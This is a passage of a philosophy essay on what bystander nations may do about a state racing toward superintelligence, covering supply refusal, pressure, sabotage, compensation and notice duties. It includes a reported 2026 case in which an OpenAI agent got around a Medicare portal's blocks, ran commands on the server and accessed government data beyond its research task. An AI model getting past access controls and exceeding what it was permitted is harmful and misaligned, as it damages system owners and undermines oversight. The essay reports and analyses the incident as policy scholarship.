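They would presumably agree that Workman may step off the track if he can, since that doesn't stop anyone saving the five. Belize could similarly repair its software, keep paper copies of hospital records and store food. Such precautions might protect it from an escaped AI agent, but would do very little against a superintelligence. Bystander nations would have to affect the race itself to protect themselves from the worst dangers.

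Bystander nations could refuse to supply the defending nation's AI effort. Belize makes no chips, but Taiwan does, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and many countries have land or electricity for datacentres. Suppose the switch in Defensive Trolley has rusted and Engineer can turn it only with a crowbar that belongs to Workman. Few people would think he had to hand it over when using it would kill him. Steinhoff, McMahan and Quong should accept this, since they all allow Workman to do more than refuse.

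Frowe's answer seems to forbid Workman from refusing to lend his crowbar, because the five will die without it. But the limit she sets on our duty to use ourselves for others may also apply to our property. Workman's case would be weaker if he had already lent the crowbar and then snatched it back while someone was using it to turn the switch. By analogy, a country may decline to host a datacentre, but on Frowe's view it might act wrongly if it cut the power during a training run that was protecting other people.

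Middle powers could also jointly press the racing states. If they only argue, the racing states still decide, and none of the four answers gives a reason to object. Threatening export bans or tariffs is more like jamming the switch. Such threats would be permissible on McMahan's answer, but not on Frowe's if they stopped a justified race.

The four answers also differ about who may take part. If Engineer is liable, as Steinhoff's argument implies, any passer-by may help Workman, because her loss of rights does not depend on who he is. A permission based on the special value of Workman's own life belongs only to him and perhaps to people close to him. This restriction matters less in an AI race, because a runaway system would endanger Canadians and Kenyans as well as Belizeans, so each country in a coalition could say it was acting for its own people.

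Sabotage is the hardest case. Corrupting a training run from a distance is much like jamming the switch, so an endangered country could do it on McMahan's view if nobody got hurt, but not on Frowe's. Quong most clearly permits resistance that leaves the five safe, but successful sabotage would stop the race and end whatever protection the race gave. His view fits better if the United States had already won and its system was beginning to escape, because other countries could then attack the system without undoing the victory.

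Steinhoff's answer could permit sabotage that killed people, but only if the force were necessary and proportionate. With invented figures, an added risk of one percentage point amounts to 4,000 expected deaths in Belize, so a raid that killed a dozen engineers might seem proportionate. But the raid might also kill a cleaner, or a patient whose hospital ran its equipment from the same datacentre, and it might start a war. If it added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people, the expected toll would be 5 million.

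Belize could outweigh that figure only by counting everyone in other countries whom the raid would make safer. But then it would also have to count everyone whom racing protects. Since we are supposing that racing prevents far more harm than it causes, stopping it would do more harm than good by that count. Belizeans can defend lethal sabotage of a justified race only by giving their own lives extra weight or by holding that the engineers have lost their rights.

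### If the race is not justified

Racing is unjustified if it does not prevent enough harm or if a safer option was available. The officials and executives who chose to race would then be responsible for an unjust threat, and on all four answers their victims could resist them and other countries could help. Frowe's argument would no longer apply, because nobody has a duty to carry out an unjustified act, and McMahan's rule against killing would no longer protect the people responsible.

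The ordinary limits on defence would apply here too. A country that could stop the race by refusing to export chips may not bomb a laboratory instead. Cleaners and hospital patients would still be bystanders, and a war would kill people like them who had nothing to do with the race.

Belize may also not know whether the race is justified, since the reasons for it might depend on secret intelligence about China. If Belizeans helped to kill engineers because they wrongly thought the race was unjustified, they would be in much the same position as the homeowner in Mistake. Bystander nations therefore have a strong reason to prefer refusing supplies and pressing for a treaty, which are easy to justify whether or not the racing state is in the right.

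### Paying for a justified harm

Even if Workman may not stop Engineer, Workman's family can still claim compensation. David Clark, writing about people who only appear to pose a threat, says a right against harm normally brings standing to complain, compensation, permission to fight back and help from other people. He thinks a person can lose these while keeping the right. Similarly, a victim of a justified act may keep some and lose others.

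Steinhoff thinks it is hard to separate compensation from resistance. He argues that because Frowe accepts that the bomber must compensate his victims, she can't explain why he isn't liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the two with the example of a government that demolishes houses to build a road. The owners should get compensation, but it doesn't follow that they may use force to stop the bulldozers.

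Two American cases suggest the same. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the family were injured when the boat was wrecked. The court held that they could sue the owner. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. Under these rulings, a dock owner may not cast off a boat sheltering from a storm, but he can claim compensation for the damage it does.

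These cases show that owing compensation doesn't automatically make a person liable, but they don't show that Workman isn't permitted to resist, because they concern houses and docks, which money can replace. It is much easier to say that an owner must let someone damage his dock than that Workman must let someone kill him.

International law treats compensation similarly. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for material loss. Hungary accepted this in the dispute over the Danube dams. So even if the United States could excuse its racing by pleading necessity, it might owe compensation for an accident in Belize.

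Compensation after the harm would be meaningful if an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital for a week. But if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, so the United States would have to pay for the risk in advance. American transport regulators value the prevention of one death at about $13 million. At that price, a 1% risk of killing all 6.5 billion people in bystander nations would cost about $845 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Even the 0.06% risk that the earlier formula allowed would cost about $51 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States.

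No government will pay that much. A government might object that people in poor countries often accept risks for much less, but they do so mainly because they need the money, which is a poor reason to pay them less for endangering them. A payment also can't count as the price of a risk unless the people who bear the risk could have refused it.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into a government website in Australia, which has no programme to win the AI race. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

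OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks. According to OpenAI, it could run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the data it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

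After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security staff reviewed past activity and had recorded the breach by 12 August. They told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, they emailed an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public.

Australian officials were slow as well. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. The agency's head of security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it unless both sides agreed.

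Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the hack on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He said Australia had told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, of its "extreme concern", and he criticised the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said OpenAI's contacts with three other Australian websites seemed normal. That was too reassuring, because one of the three was the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public.

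Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that he apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he attributed the delay to the company wanting to know more before it told anyone. He said it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

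Police have not charged anyone. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

The harm to Australia was small, and it didn't come from an act of national defence, since a private company's agent was looking up medical spending. OpenAI therefore can't use any of the arguments for racing to excuse it, and Australia isn't in Workman's position. But AI development still harmed a third country, and OpenAI knew about it for weeks before the victims did. Unlike Workman, who can see the trolley, a country that doesn't know what is happening on its own servers can't avoid the harm, resist it or seek compensation.

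### What Australia did about it

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident but did not publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm that the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to stop. The government intends to bring its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

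Albanese said that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but they advise the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents. Until a law passes, companies can decide whether to report incidents to Australia, as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both would welcome a legal duty to do so.

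Australia has also bargained over what AI companies want from it. It refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from its copyright laws when they train models, and told them to negotiate licences with copyright owners. But its government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, and security agencies argue that this would bring "access and influence". Hosting is almost the opposite of refusing sites. A host can inspect a datacentre or threaten to close it, which Belize can't do. But the host takes some part in the race, and it may hesitate to use its power once thousands of jobs depend on the datacentre. The minister for home affairs and the head of domestic intelligence have warned that other states might use local datacentres for foreign interference.

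None of these measures would stop a justified race, so even Frowe would have little reason to object to them. Australia is mostly regulating what companies do to Australians, which is more like putting a fence around Workman than blowing up the switch.

Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate that Australia had helped to shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and would do so again on AI, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. The UN already offers a place to start. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but neither body can order a company to slow down.

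Few bystander nations could do what Australia did. Australia has a large market, and its ministers can complain directly to Altman. If an agent had broken into a government server in Belize City, OpenAI might have sent the same email to a similar inbox, but Kwon probably would not have flown to Belmopan to explain. Small countries would be treated equally well only if the states where the companies are based required it.

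### What a racing state could owe beforehand

Compensation would be useless after the worst outcomes, so a racing state has to meet most of its obligations to bystander nations beforehand. The least demanding duty is to give notice. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, and workers at a Swedish power station raised the alarm after detecting radiation. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to notify any country a nuclear accident may affect. A similar rule for AI could require notice within days. Information Age quotes Anthropic's head of safeguards promising to tell Australian authorities about such an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner", so a company can't easily claim that this deadline is impossible to meet.

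Notice after an accident doesn't help a country judge the risk beforehand. For that, a bystander such as Belize would need safety information, including test results, a company's precautions, and the company's estimate of how much danger racing adds. If the racing state worries that its rival would learn too much, it could keep a system's design secret and still let inspectors from bystander nations see how the system behaved in tests. An inspector from Uruguay is also less likely than an American official to play down a danger to Uruguayans.

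Kwon told the committee that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible, but if American companies create the danger, there is a good case for making them pay for the protection. The case also applies to countries that can't afford a cyber security centre that runs day and night, as Australia's does. Paying for defences has one advantage over paying damages, which is that the money arrives while it can still prevent harm.

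A voice in decisions is more controversial. If racing really is the lesser evil, the state doesn't need Belize's permission, any more than Engineer needs Workman's, and if every country had a veto, any one of them could block something that protected all the rest. But the state would still have reason to ask. Belizeans know better than officials in Washington how much they fear Chinese domination, and they may not want the benefit that the race is supposed to bring them. The state has to ask before it builds the datacentres and begins the training run, while the answer can still change its plans.

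Finally, a racing state could promise a share of the benefits, such as new medicines, cheap access to AI or part of the profits. This would distribute risk and reward more fairly, and it is close to what Belize's prime minister asked for at the United Nations. But Belizeans would receive their share only if the race went well, so the promise could make the risk more worth taking but couldn't compensate anyone the race killed. A state that took the promise seriously would start by sharing the benefits of the AI it already has.
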